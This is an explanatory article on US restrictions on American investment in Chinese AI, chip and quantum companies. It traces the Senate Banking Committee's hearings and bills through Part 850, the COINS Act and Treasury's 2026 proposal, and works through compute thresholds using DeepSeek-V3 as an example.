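# The Senate Banking Committee and US Restrictions on Investment in Chinese AI

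## Outbound investment restrictions and the Senate Banking Committee's part in them

The United States restricts investment by its citizens and companies in Chinese firms that work on artificial intelligence, semiconductors and quantum technology. Outbound investment is investment in foreign companies or in projects abroad. The federal government left most of it unregulated until January 2, 2025, when the Treasury Department's Outbound Investment Security Program took effect. The program prohibits some deals and requires investors to report others. The Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs (the Senate Banking Committee) handled much of the lawmaking behind the program. It also oversees export controls and the screening of foreign investment in the United States.

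As of early December 2026, the outbound investment program still operates under Treasury's original regulations, known as Part 850. In December 2025, Congress wrote the program into statute and expanded it through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). On October 22, 2026, Treasury proposed new regulations to implement the act. It is accepting comments until December 7, and the act requires final rules by March 13, 2027.

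The proposal goes much further than Part 850. Under the current rules, whether an investment in a Chinese AI developer is forbidden, reportable or neither depends on the system's purpose and the amount of computing used to train it. The new text would prohibit investment in covered companies that develop any "super intelligence system", according to WilmerHale's client note *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The phrase is President Trump's favored term for AI in general, not specifically for AI that surpasses humans, as ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) explains. Treasury would also add biotechnology, which the COINS Act does not list. The act lets the Treasury secretary add technologies after consulting congressional committees and the public, according to the department's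 announcement, reprinted as *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, called the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that has mostly been relaxed about technology controls, in *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026).

### One deal under four sets of rules

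Suppose a venture fund in California buys a tenth of the shares in a Beijing start-up that trains AI models. One of the fund's partners joins the board, introduces the founders to engineers and future investors, and lets the start-up use the fund's name. Four bodies of US law could conceivably apply.

One is foreign investment review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that Treasury leads. CFIUS reviews investment coming into the country, mainly mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreigner control of a US business. If the Beijing start-up bought a chip designer in Texas, CFIUS could examine the purchase, attach conditions to it or send it to the president, who can block it. CFIUS can't review the California fund's purchase, because no US business changes hands.

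Export controls come closer to restricting outbound investment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods, software and technology need an export license. Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who then chaired the Banking Committee, said at a September 2022 hearing that the controls can depend on the technology itself, its use, or its user (Senate Banking Committee, *Examining Outbound Investment*, 2023). The fund would need a license to send the start-up controlled chip designs, but money, introductions and general advice on running a company are not exports.

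How much that leaves uncovered is disputed. The committee's senior Republican, Pat Toomey of Pennsylvania, pointed out at the same hearing that the bureau could already block any transfer of technology or technical know-how made in the course of an investment. Toomey quoted Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who wanted to catch investments that "circumvent the spirit of export controls", and objected that a spirit is hard to define. The objection has some force. If the concern is the transfer of technology such as blueprints, the law already covered it in 2022, and the case for a separate program has to rest on what investors bring besides technology.

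Sanctions apply to people and companies that the government has put on a list, and they bar Americans from some or all dealings with them. The fund's purchase would break sanctions rules only if the start-up, or someone who owns it, were on such a list. The outbound program instead covers companies based on what they do, so even a start-up that no agency has heard of can be a "covered foreign person", the program's term for a company or person tied to a country of concern and engaged in a listed technology. The COINS Act allows but does not require Treasury to publish a database of such companies, according to *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, whose nonpartisan staff do research for Congress.

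The fund must find out what the start-up builds and classify the deal itself. If the start-up's work falls in the prohibited tier, the fund may not invest. If it falls in the notifiable tier, the fund may invest but must tell Treasury. If it falls in neither, the program imposes no requirements on the deal. No official reviews and approves each investment, whereas CFIUS officials examine every deal filed with them. In 2023 CFIUS cleared 66 percent of its filings within the first 30 or 45 days, and the rest took longer or ended in some other way. Paul Rosen, then the Treasury official in charge of investment security, gave senators that figure in a July 2024 hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026). Much of the argument over the outbound program is about wording because funds must rely on its definitions, rather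 than a case officer's decision, to determine whether a deal is allowed.

### Why the subject falls to a banking committee

The Senate's rules assign bills to committees by subject. Vote Smart's *Legislative Committees* reproduces the Banking Committee's list of subjects, which includes "export controls" and "economic stabilization and defense production" alongside banks and deposit insurance. The list does not name investment screening, but the subject falls under defense production because Congress placed CFIUS's powers in the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets the president direct industry toward defense needs. According to the committee's own list of subcommittees, the subcommittee on national security and international trade and finance handles both export controls and the Defense Production Act.

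In 2024, Brown called oversight of these powers "a core element of this Committee's work." The COINS Act tied the outbound program to the same body of law. The act's main part became Title VIII of the Defense Production Act, according to the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the text of the October proposal.

The House splits the subject between its Financial Services Committee, which handles CFIUS and the Defense Production Act, and its Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls. A provision of export law that PolicyRisk's *Congressional Committees* (2026) reprints reflects this split. It pairs Senate Banking with House Foreign Affairs and adds the Armed Services committees of both chambers. The Armed Services committees also matter because their yearly defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), nearly always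 passes, so sponsors of other measures try to attach them to it. The 2018 laws on CFIUS and export controls and the COINS Act were all enacted as part of the NDAA.

Brown led the committee's Democrats for most of the period, first as ranking member (the senior member of the minority) under the Idaho Republican Mike Crapo and then, from 2021, as chair. Toomey was ranking member until the end of 2022. Tim Scott of South Carolina succeeded him and became chair in January 2025, with Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts as ranking member. Warren is "poised to take over" in 2027, after the Democrats' victory in the November elections, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Elizabeth Warren Gears Up to Take On Wall Street* (2026).

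Warren has already used the committee's export laws while in the minority. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) describes a July 2026 letter in which she invoked the 2018 export control act to require documents from the Commerce Department about loopholes in its controls on advanced chips.

### What Congress left out in 2018

The idea of reviewing outbound deals reached the committee well before any program existed. In 2017 Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, introduced the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), mainly to strengthen CFIUS against Chinese purchases of US technology firms. An early version would also have let CFIUS review some outbound deals. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' commentary, that version covered cases in which US "critical technology companies" contributed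 intellectual property to foreign companies through arrangements such as joint ventures, but exempted ordinary dealings with customers.

Crapo and Brown's draft amendment, announced in the Senate Banking Committee's *Banking Committee Releases Discussion Draft on CFIUS Reform* (2018), replaced FIRRMA's joint venture provision with a tighter export control process for "emerging" and "foundational" technologies, as Covington's *CFIUS Developments Senate Banking Committee Releases Draft Managers Amendment to FIRRMA* (2018) reported. Covington's *CFIUS Developments House and Senate Committees Hold Markup of CFIUS* (2018) reported that the committee adopted the amendment unanimously on May 22, 2018. The House Financial Services Committee made much the same choice. This left joint ventures and the technology they transfer "under the jurisdiction of export controls", according to American Action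 Forum's *The Current Status of Reforms to the Foreign Investment Review Process*.

President Trump signed FIRRMA on August 13, 2018, together with the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which gave the export control system a permanent basis in statute. Both were part of that year's defense act (Mortlock, Aiyar and colleagues, 2018, *Significant Changes to CFIUS Review Process and Export Controls Finalized*). According to *David Hanke Testimony* (Hanke, 2021), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the Information Technology Industry Council were among the groups that supported the final FIRRMA, "in part because it was paired with" ECRA. The Congressional Research Service finds that the outbound provisions were "diluted or eliminated" after "business pressure and other policy considerations".

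The dropped provision differed from today's program in that it dealt with technology companies handing over intellectual property. The California fund in the example above contributes none, so its purchase would probably have escaped review even if the committee had left the text unchanged. Regulation of the money itself, and of the help that comes with it, came later, first from the president and then from Congress.

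### Executive Order 14105

On August 9, 2023, President Biden signed the order that created the program under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That law, which is also the basis for most US sanctions, lets a president act only after declaring a national emergency about a threat from abroad. *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (Biden, 2023) found that "countries of concern" were pursuing long-term strategies to advance technologies critical to their armed forces, intelligence services, surveillance and cyber operations, while removing the barriers between civilian and military industry. It declared their progress an "unusual and extraordinary threat" and found that some US investments risked making it worse.

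The link between investment and threat was new. Biden pointed to the "intangible benefits" that often come with American money: standing and prominence, help with management, networks of investors and talent, access to markets, and easier access to further financing. An argument based on money alone would be weak, because China does not lack capital. The order is aimed at cases such as an American investor joining the board of a start-up in Beijing. It contains no estimate of how much such help has contributed to Chinese military technology. Brown had conceded in 2022 that nobody knew how much US investments were helping adversaries catch up, which is an argument for requiring investors to report their investments, whether or not the government should prohibit them.

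The order names three fields: semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and artificial intelligence. Its annex lists one country of concern, China, with Hong Kong and Macau. Within the three fields Biden directed Treasury, in consultation with the Commerce Department, to set up two tiers:

- Notifiable transactions involve technologies that "may contribute to the threat". US persons may go ahead but must inform Treasury.
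- Prohibited transactions involve technologies that "pose a particularly acute national security threat", because they could significantly advance a country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. US persons may not take part, directly or indirectly.

Under Biden's order, Treasury can void a prohibited deal or force the investor to sell, and it can exempt a deal in the national interest. Biden left it to the regulations to define which kinds of deal are covered and how powerful an AI system must be before investment in its maker becomes reportable or forbidden.

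### From the order to Part 850

Treasury took about fifteen months to complete the outbound investment regulations. It first asked for comments, before drafting any rules, in an advance notice titled *Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products in Countries of Concern* (2023). It published the draft in the summer of 2024 as *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024). The Commerce Department, which supplied much of the technical knowledge, told the Banking Committee in July 2024 that it had consulted more than 450 stakeholders. Treasury published the final regulations on November 15, 2024, and they took effect on January 2, 2025, less than three weeks before Biden left office.

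Part 850 has both prohibited and notifiable tiers for semiconductors and AI, but only a prohibited tier for quantum technology. Treasury described the scope as deliberately narrow, aimed at investments likely to bring the Chinese company both capital and intangible benefits. Some business groups welcomed that approach but warned that foreign competitors could take up whatever US firms gave up in China.

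In the program's first 21 months, Treasury received about 100 notifications from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individual investors. This small number is hard to interpret, since it excludes deals that investors abandoned because of the rules and deals they failed to report. Treasury has been separately monitoring for unreported and possibly prohibited investments.

Because the outbound investment program rested on an emergency order, it could last only as long as presidents wanted to keep it. The Trump administration kept it and in 2025 was reviewing whether its controls were sufficient. The COINS Act has since given the program its own statutory basis for seven years.

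### Timeline

- May 22, 2018: The Senate Banking Committee approves FIRRMA without CFIUS review of outbound deals.
- August 13, 2018: President Trump signs FIRRMA and ECRA.
- September 29, 2022: The committee holds a hearing on outbound investment.
- August 9, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14105.
- August 14, 2023: Treasury publishes its advance notice.
- July 5, 2024: Treasury publishes its draft of Part 850.
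- November 15, 2024: Treasury publishes the final Part 850.
- January 2, 2025: Part 850 takes effect.
- December 18, 2025: The COINS Act becomes law as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026.
- October 22, 2026: Treasury proposes regulations to carry out the COINS Act.
- December 7, 2026: The comment period closes.
- March 13, 2027: Final regulations are due under the COINS Act.

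## From notification to prohibition: the hearings, the bills and the COINS Act

Between 2020 and 2025, members of Congress proposed three ways to handle a purchase like the California fund's. Under a notice rule, the fund must tell Treasury about the deal, but Treasury can't stop it. Under case-by-case review, nicknamed "reverse CFIUS", officials examine the deal and can block it. Under prohibition by category, the government describes the forbidden investments in advance, and the fund must work out whether the start-up fits the description.

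The Senate sponsors first proposed review, cut it back to notification alone in 2023, and ended up with both prohibition and notification. Most of the arguments for and against each design had come up at a Banking Committee hearing in 2022.

### The case for acting

On September 29, 2022, the committee heard from Senators Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and John Cornyn, who were sponsoring a review bill, and then from four outside witnesses. Biden had not yet issued an order, though the press was reporting that one was close. Those in favor of acting argued that American investors bring know-how as well as money, that export controls don't cover that know-how, and that the government can't see where the investments go.

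Sarah Bauerle Danzman, an Indiana University professor who had worked on CFIUS matters at the State Department, gave the fullest account of the know-how that investors bring, in testimony recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's transcript. A multinational that builds a plant in China buys from local suppliers, teaches them management and quality control, and connects them to foreign buyers. Local firms that join such supply chains are more likely to become exporters and to make complex products. Venture funds bring the kind of help the California fund gives its start-up. They had backed 42 percent of the companies that went public in the United States between 1974 and 2015.

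This is decent evidence that investors' help matters in general. None of it measures what Americans have added to Chinese AI or chip companies.

Toomey replied that China has plenty of capital, so any problem must lie in expertise and ways of doing business, which are "much more difficult to define". Richard Ashooh, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department and now worked for the chip equipment maker Lam Research, took nearly the opposite view. He thought the only real gap was cash, because a Chinese company that couldn't receive American technology could still receive American investment. If both skeptics were right, closing that gap would achieve little, since China already had plenty of cash.

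Ashooh argued that export controls already cover know-how because they define technology mainly as information, so they control a device's manual as well as the device. Toomey had already asked Bauerle Danzman to name a specific deal that the existing rules missed. She knew of some but declined to identify the companies, and offered a hypothetical instead. Commerce had just restricted exports of a type of electronic design software, but an American company could still invest in a Chinese firm that was developing its own version without any controlled American technology. The deal would not need an export license, yet it would help China replace the software that the United States was withholding.

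The example shows that a gap can exist, but not how many deals fall into it. Ashooh had not come across such a deal while in office.

Few disputed that the government lacked information. The available data sorted investments by sector, which was too coarse to distinguish a firm selling office software from one researching advanced chips. Bauerle Danzman saw this as a reason to start by requiring notification. Thomas Feddo, who had overseen CFIUS at Treasury, wanted more study before any new program. He said that Congress had held about half a dozen hearings before rewriting the CFIUS law in 2018, and that it should compare the risk from outbound investment with the risk from espionage and hacking before deciding where to spend money.

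### How narrow, and by whose authority

Toomey was willing to consider a notice rule, but thought it should apply "at a maximum" to direct investments in Chinese entities working on technologies that an American exporter would need a license to send to China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Toomey Warns Against Establishing a Flawed Outbound Investment Regime* (2022). Ashooh preferred to amend existing law. The export regulations had recently defined the "support" that Americans give foreigners to include financing, and Ashooh thought this definition could be used to limit investment without creating a new regime.

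Robert Strayer spoke for the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group of 80 technology companies. He asked for clear rules, because an American bidder waiting months for a government review can lose the deal to a foreign rival. He also saw a problem with Toomey's limit, since export controls are very specific and a control on one application of AI shouldn't turn into a ban on investing in AI generally. Treasury's October 2026 proposal, which would cover any AI system, comes close to what Strayer warned against.

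Bauerle Danzman also wanted a narrow program. She would have started from the export control list and added a few emerging technologies after public comment. She doubted that a copy of CFIUS would work. CFIUS can stop a foreigner from buying an American company, but an American multinational investing abroad can route money through a third country, and Beijing can forbid a Chinese company to give US officials the technical details that a review needs. These problems matter somewhat less for a prohibition, which doesn't require officials to study every deal, although Treasury still needs evidence to enforce it.

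The witnesses also disagreed over whether the president should act before Congress. Bauerle Danzman thought an executive order would allow some experimenting before Congress legislated, and pointed out that CFIUS was created by an order in 1975 and that Congress began writing it into law in 1988. Toomey and Feddo objected strongly. Toomey expected an order to set no limits on which technologies a president could add later, and recalled that presidents of both parties had stretched national security powers to impose tariffs. Cornyn preferred a statute too, but that same week he had joined Casey and the Democratic leaders of both chambers in urging Biden to act.

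### Five texts in five years

| Measure | Power to block deals | Notice | Technologies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Critical Capabilities Defense Act (2020 to 2022) | Yes, case by case | Before the deal | Broad sectors | Shelved in 2022 |
| Outbound Investment Transparency Act (2023) | None | 14 days before most deals | Six fields | Passed the Senate, then dropped |
| Spending bill text (December 2024) | Treasury may prohibit | Within 30 days after completion | Detailed list in the text | Fell with the bill |
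| FIGHT China Act (2025) | Treasury may prohibit | Within 14 days | Detailed list in the text | Passed the Senate in October 2025 |
| COINS Act (2025) | Treasury may prohibit | Within 30 days after completion | Five fields, which Treasury defines and can add to | Law since December 18, 2025 |

Casey introduced the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act in 2020, during the pandemic shortages, to keep sensitive technology from adversaries and to keep manufacturing in the United States. He told the committee about Pennsylvania's lost factory jobs. Bauerle Danzman thought investment screening was a poor tool for protecting manufacturing, since blocking a factory abroad doesn't make one at home profitable. Feddo complained that the bill left key terms undefined and could have forced virtually any American firm doing business internationally to seek permission for its deals. Congress set the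 bill aside in favor of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress outlines scope of notification process for outbound investment in non-US jurisdictions* (2023).

The two senators returned with a much narrower bill, the Outbound Investment Transparency Act, which would have made companies report investments in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea but given Treasury no power to stop them. Treasury could define the six fields but apparently couldn't add to them. *Insight into the Senate's Outbound Investment Mechanism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Biden administration had encouraged the sponsors to scale back.

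The sponsors also addressed Toomey's complaint that know-how is hard to define. According to Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Casey Outbound Investment Amendment Passes Senate* (2023), the bill covered transfers of technology through board representation, operational cooperation or business services. On July 25, 2023, the Senate attached it to the annual defense bill by 91 votes to 6. The Washington Examiner's *Senate mostly unified on China provisions despite NDAA fights* lists the six opponents, two of whom, Kyrsten Sinema and Thom Tillis, sat on the Banking Committee at the time of the 2022 hearing. Biden signed his order two weeks after the vote.

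### The House and the sanctions approach

The notice bill failed because House Republicans disagreed among themselves. Patrick McHenry of North Carolina, who chaired the Financial Services Committee, warned negotiators that it "would create a new bureaucracy" to regulate Americans' investments, the Idaho Capital Sun (2023) reported. McHenry had long preferred to sanction individual Chinese companies. Michael McCaul, the Foreign Affairs chairman, wanted to go further than the Senate and restrict investment by sector. Speaker Mike Johnson kept the text out of the defense bill and told the chairmen to settle their differences in early 2024, according to Bloomberg News' *House Speaker Johnson Drops China Investment Curbs From Defense Bill* (2023).

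Investors would find McHenry's list of companies easier to follow than a sector rule. But officials have to find a company before they can list it, and a start-up can raise several rounds of American money before officials notice it.

By December 2024 negotiators had combined the approaches. Their text let Treasury prohibit some categories of investment and required notice of others. It also let the president sanction companies, whereas earlier versions had made the sanctions mandatory (EY, 2024). Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, kept the text out of that year's defense bill, according to Semafor's *US Congress drops China investment curbs from defense bill*. Congressional leaders then put the text, already called the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, in a stopgap spending bill (Axios, *Congress slips AI China competition bills into CR*, 2024).

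The spending bill collapsed within days. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and an ally of President-elect Trump, campaigned against it online, and Republican leaders replaced it with a shorter bill that left out the investment text. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, suggested that Musk had wanted to protect Tesla's business in China. As evidence of motive, *DeLauro in Letter to Congressional Leadership* (2024) cites Tesla's Shanghai plant, which made about half of the company's cars. The public record offers only weak support for the allegation. The Musk posts quoted in Axios' *Tech measures in limbo after CR collapse* (2024) attack the spending bill as a whole, and the investment text did not list cars or batteries among its technologies.

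Cornyn reintroduced the text on March 13, 2025, as the Foreign Investment Guardrails to Help Thwart (FIGHT) China Act. *Cornyn offers House-crafted outbound investment bill with bipartisan support* (Fortnam, 2025) describes it as "identical in all but name" to what the House had nearly passed in December. Its sponsors now included both leaders of the Banking Committee, Scott as chair and Warren as ranking member. The Senate passed it in October as part of the defense bill.

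Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Cortez Masto, Colleagues' Outbound Investment Legislation to Counter China Passes Senate* (2025) presents the bill as building on his earlier work. The House also deserves a good share of the credit. The final law takes its name from the House text, and its sanctions section follows the approach McHenry favored when he blocked Cornyn's bill in 2023. DeLauro described the 2024 text as the product of negotiations between the two chambers.

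### What the COINS Act requires and what it allows

In the act, Congress made reporting compulsory but left every ban to the executive branch. Treasury "may" prohibit investments in the technologies it classes as prohibited, but it "shall" require notice of investments in notifiable ones, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI legislation. If Treasury chooses not to ban investment in a prohibited technology, investors must report those deals instead. The deadline of March 13, 2027, applies to the rules on notice, and the act sets no date for rules on prohibition.

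Investors have 30 days after a deal closes to report it, whereas the 2023 bill would generally have required notice 14 days before closing. Treasury will therefore learn of most notifiable deals too late to discourage them. Little case-by-case review remains. An investor can ask Treasury in confidence whether a deal is prohibited, but the answer isn't binding. Treasury can also still exempt a prohibited deal in the national interest.

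The act's separate sanctions power applies only to Chinese companies. The president may bar Americans from buying significant amounts of shares or debt in a company that knowingly has significant operations in China's defense or surveillance technology sectors, according to CustomsMobile's *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security* (2025), which reprints the rest of the act. This power could apply to stock market purchases, which the prohibition and notice rules do not cover.

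Congress authorized $150 million for each of the first two fiscal years that begin after enactment, 2027 and 2028, but must still appropriate the money separately. The sum is large compared with earlier funding. Bauerle Danzman had told the committee that the 2018 CFIUS law provided $20 million a year for five years to help agencies handle their expanded duties. The act also lets the president hire up to 15 people outside the usual civil service procedures, and lets Treasury and Commerce do the same without a numerical cap.

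The act expires on December 18, 2032. The restrictions could continue after that, because Congress left the president's emergency powers intact, and a president could use them to extend the program by order.

### The committee's continuing powers

The act gives the Banking Committee and its House counterparts several ways to supervise the program:

- The Treasury and Commerce secretaries, or officials they choose, must testify every year on the security threats from American investment in countries of concern. The first testimony is due by December 18, 2026. The 2024 text had no provision for sending a substitute.
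- Treasury must tell the committees about any exemption from the prohibition within five business days of granting it, and explain the national interest involved.
- Treasury must report by June 18, 2027, and every year after that, on its enforcement actions, the notices it has received, the parties to each deal and any trends.
- The chair and ranking member of a committee can jointly ask Treasury to assess a technology. Treasury must decide whether it may pose an "acute threat" in the hands of a country of concern, explain its answer and, if it may, recommend prohibition or notice.

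These are mostly powers to obtain information. The committee can't veto an exemption, and Treasury can recommend restricting a technology without then doing so. Still, the reports should resolve the complaint Brown and others made in 2022 that nobody knew where the money was going, at least for deals that investors report.

As chair from January 2027, Warren would decide which hearings to hold, and Treasury's final rules and first annual report are both due in her first six months. The joint requests would still need the signature of the committee's senior Republican as well as hers, just as Scott has needed her signature. This may not be much of an obstacle, since the two parties' leaders on the committee agreed on the FIGHT China Act.

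### Did Congress set clear limits?

Toomey left the Senate before it passed any of these bills. The COINS Act only partly meets his demand for clear statutory boundaries. It names six countries of concern (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro) and gives Treasury no power to add others. It lists many kinds of deal that fall outside the program, puts the burden of proof on Treasury in enforcement cases, and has an end date.

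The COINS Act sets loose limits on which technologies the program can cover. The failed 2024 text, in AGORA's *Further Continuing Appropriations and Disaster Relief Supplemental Appropriations Act* (2024), contained pages of specifications for chips, AI models and quantum devices, some tied to the export control list as Toomey had wanted. The COINS Act has five headings, one of which is "artificial intelligence systems". Treasury defines their technical parameters and can add new categories that would enable a country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. It must first consult the committees and invite public comment, but it doesn't need the committees' consent. The Act doesn't confine the program to technologies that require an export license.

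The 2024 text already let Treasury update the technical thresholds, and the final act added the power to create new categories of prohibited technology. The usual argument for leaving such matters to an agency, that technical thresholds go out of date, is sound but doesn't explain this addition. Treasury's annual report would have advised Congress on whether to amend the definition of prohibited technology under the 2024 text, but under the COINS Act it covers the technologies Treasury has itself identified or removed. The clause on joint requests still mentions "the amendments", apparently a leftover from the version in which Congress would have made them. Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Cortez Masto, Colleagues' Outbound Investment Measures Signed into Law* (2025) lists the broad fields but doesn't explain why the specifications were removed.

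After ten months, Treasury proposed using the new power to add biotechnology. Toomey had feared that an outbound program could become a back door for trade protection, and some of the support for this addition fits that worry. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed it as a step toward medicines "researched, developed, and made in America" and complained that American laboratories were standing empty. Treasury justifies the addition on national security grounds. The Council for Innovation Promotion, which campaigns for stronger patent rights, supports that aim but warned of unintended harm to American biotechnology (C4IP, 2026).

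## Which AI systems are covered

The COINS Act leaves Treasury to decide which AI systems are covered. Until its new rules are final, Part 850 applies. Part 850 defines an AI system very broadly, but its rules apply only to systems that meet at least one of two tests, one based on what the system is for and the other on how much computing power was used to train it. If a Chinese company's systems meet neither test, its American investors have no duties under Part 850's AI provisions.

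### The starting definition

Part 850 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Treasury matched its definition to the one in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Treasury Department Issues Proposed Rules Restricting US Outbound Investment*. The definition also includes any software, hardware or tool that runs even partly on such a system, so it covers both a program that recommends films and a television that runs the program.

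The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies doing business in China, asked Treasury to delete the part about software and hardware (USCBC 2024). Treasury kept it but stressed in the final rule that the rule covers only companies that develop AI systems, according to the National Law Review. A Chinese manufacturer that fine-tunes another firm's model (trains it a little further on its own data) to sort its own invoices is not a developer, because the rule excludes strictly internal, non-commercial use. A company that sells the resulting product can't rely on that exclusion.

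This breadth matters little under Part 850 because the two tests exclude most ordinary software. It would matter much more under Treasury's October 2026 proposal, which drops both tests.

### What the system is for

Part 850 sorts uses into two tiers:

- **Prohibited:** The company designs the system exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intends it for one of those uses.
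- **Notifiable:** The company designs the system for one of those uses among others, or intends it for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses) or the control of robots.

Military uses include weapons targeting, combat simulation and weapons design. The regulation's examples for intelligence and surveillance include image recognition and location tracking.

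According to Linklaters' *Final US Regulations on Outbound Foreign Investment*, Treasury intended its 2024 draft to ban investment in AI built exclusively for the military, require notice of investment in dual-use technology with security applications, and exempt purely civilian systems.

The same face recognition software can unlock office doors or track people across a city. If a company designed it for both purposes, an American investor must at least report the deal. If the company intends to sell it to the police for mass surveillance, the investor can't invest. The software may be identical in both cases, so the investor has to check the company's contracts, marketing and customers.

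Intentions can also change, and a company may not control what happens to its technology. The Treasury Department said in its 2024 draft that AI is especially risky in a country whose government tries to force companies to give technology to its military or security services. A start-up could intend to make office software and later have to give its model to the army. A test based on intended use would not catch that company, so it would be covered only if it had used enough computing power to train its model.

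Some of the notifiable uses are also vague. Rhodium Group points out that Part 850 never defined the "control of robotic systems". Software that steers a robot arm clearly qualifies, but it is uncertain whether a program that only tells warehouse robots which shelf to visit next does too.

### How much computing went into it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Part 850 prohibits investment in a company that develops a system trained with more than 10^25 operations. For systems trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the limit is 10^24. Investors must report deals involving other systems trained with more than 10^23 operations, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues Final China Outbound Investment Rule*.

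The limit for biological models is lower because a specialized model can be dangerous without being as large as a general chatbot, for instance by helping to design a pathogen. ESM3, a protein model published in 2024 by the American company EvolutionaryScale, took about 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train. A Chinese equivalent would fall just inside the prohibition.

When Treasury published its draft in July 2024, it asked for comments on thresholds of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 computing operations for notice, and 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 for prohibition. It chose the lowest option for notice, 10^23, and the middle one for prohibition, 10^25. Treasury would therefore learn about deals involving models between those two thresholds, a hundredfold range in training computation, without stopping them.

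Biden's AI order required American developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models. Treasury's general prohibition starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the order's reporting threshold, while its limit for biological models is 10^24, ten times the order's threshold.

### Two models worked through

A common estimate of training compute multiplies three numbers:

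training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text or other data it trains on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to produce a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change.

Suppose that the California fund's start-up in Beijing had built DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

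6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This amount of compute is about 33 times the threshold for notice and a third of the threshold for prohibition. Based on compute alone, the fund could buy the start-up's shares but would have to report the purchase. If the start-up intended the model for military use, the fund couldn't invest, regardless of compute.

DeepSeek-V3's design made training cheaper and also kept the model in the more lenient tier. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", which means that each token passes through only a small part of the network. If every token had used all the parameters, training on the same data would have required about 6 × 10^25 operations, well inside the prohibition.

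The estimate is easy here because DeepSeek published the figures. If a start-up publishes nothing, the fund has to ask it for them. Under its 2024 draft, Treasury would treat investors as knowing what they had reason to know, and would consider whether they had sought the information and contractual assurances that ordinary diligence should produce.

A company that makes robot arms for warehouses might train a model with 300 million parameters on 2 billion tokens of camera images and joint movements. Training would take about 3.6 × 10^18 operations, roughly 1/28,000 of the threshold for notice. The fund would still have to report an investment in the company to Treasury, because the model controls robots. If the company adapted the model to steer military vehicles, Part 850 would prohibit the investment. If it retrained the model to recommend products in an online shop, the fund would not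 have to report the investment.

Treasury enforces the duty to report even for small deals. In July 2026 it fined an American company $200,000 after a subsidiary invested $92,500 in a Chinese AI and robotics company without the required notice, according to AiSeek's *U.S. Treasury proposes expanding high-tech investment restrictions on China* (2026).

### How Congress defined AI

The FIGHT China Act would have specified in statute which AI models were covered, whereas Casey and Cornyn's 2023 bill and the COINS Act named only the field. The COINS Act's looser wording made the October proposal easier to write, because Treasury needs only to defend its own definition rather than explain, as the FIGHT China Act would have required, how a power to update thresholds allowed it to abolish them. Congress authorized Treasury to set technical parameters without prescribing how narrow they must be,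 though a critic could still argue that a ban on every kind of AI system contains no technical parameter at all.

### The proposed ban on "SI systems"

Proposed Part 851 would replace both tests with a single test of whether the Chinese company develops a "super intelligence system", or SI system. Americans could not make a covered investment in a company that does. According to *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, the name refers to AI in general, which the Trump administration renamed by executive order. Rhodium Group says the new definition covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software (programs that carry out tasks on their own), industrial and humanoid robots, autonomous vehicles and drones.

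The table shows how both sets of rules apply to the earlier examples, assuming the company developed the model itself and has no other relevant business.

| What the Chinese company develops | Part 850 | Proposed Part 851 |
|---|---|---|
| A general model like DeepSeek-V3 | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| A small model that controls warehouse robots | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| A small model that recommends products in an online shop | No duty | Prohibited |

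The treatment of the shop's model changes the most, from no duty to a ban. In its note, Wiley calls the changes to the covered technologies "modest". That description is reasonable for the program as a whole, which keeps its structure of notices and prohibitions, but it is hard to defend for AI.

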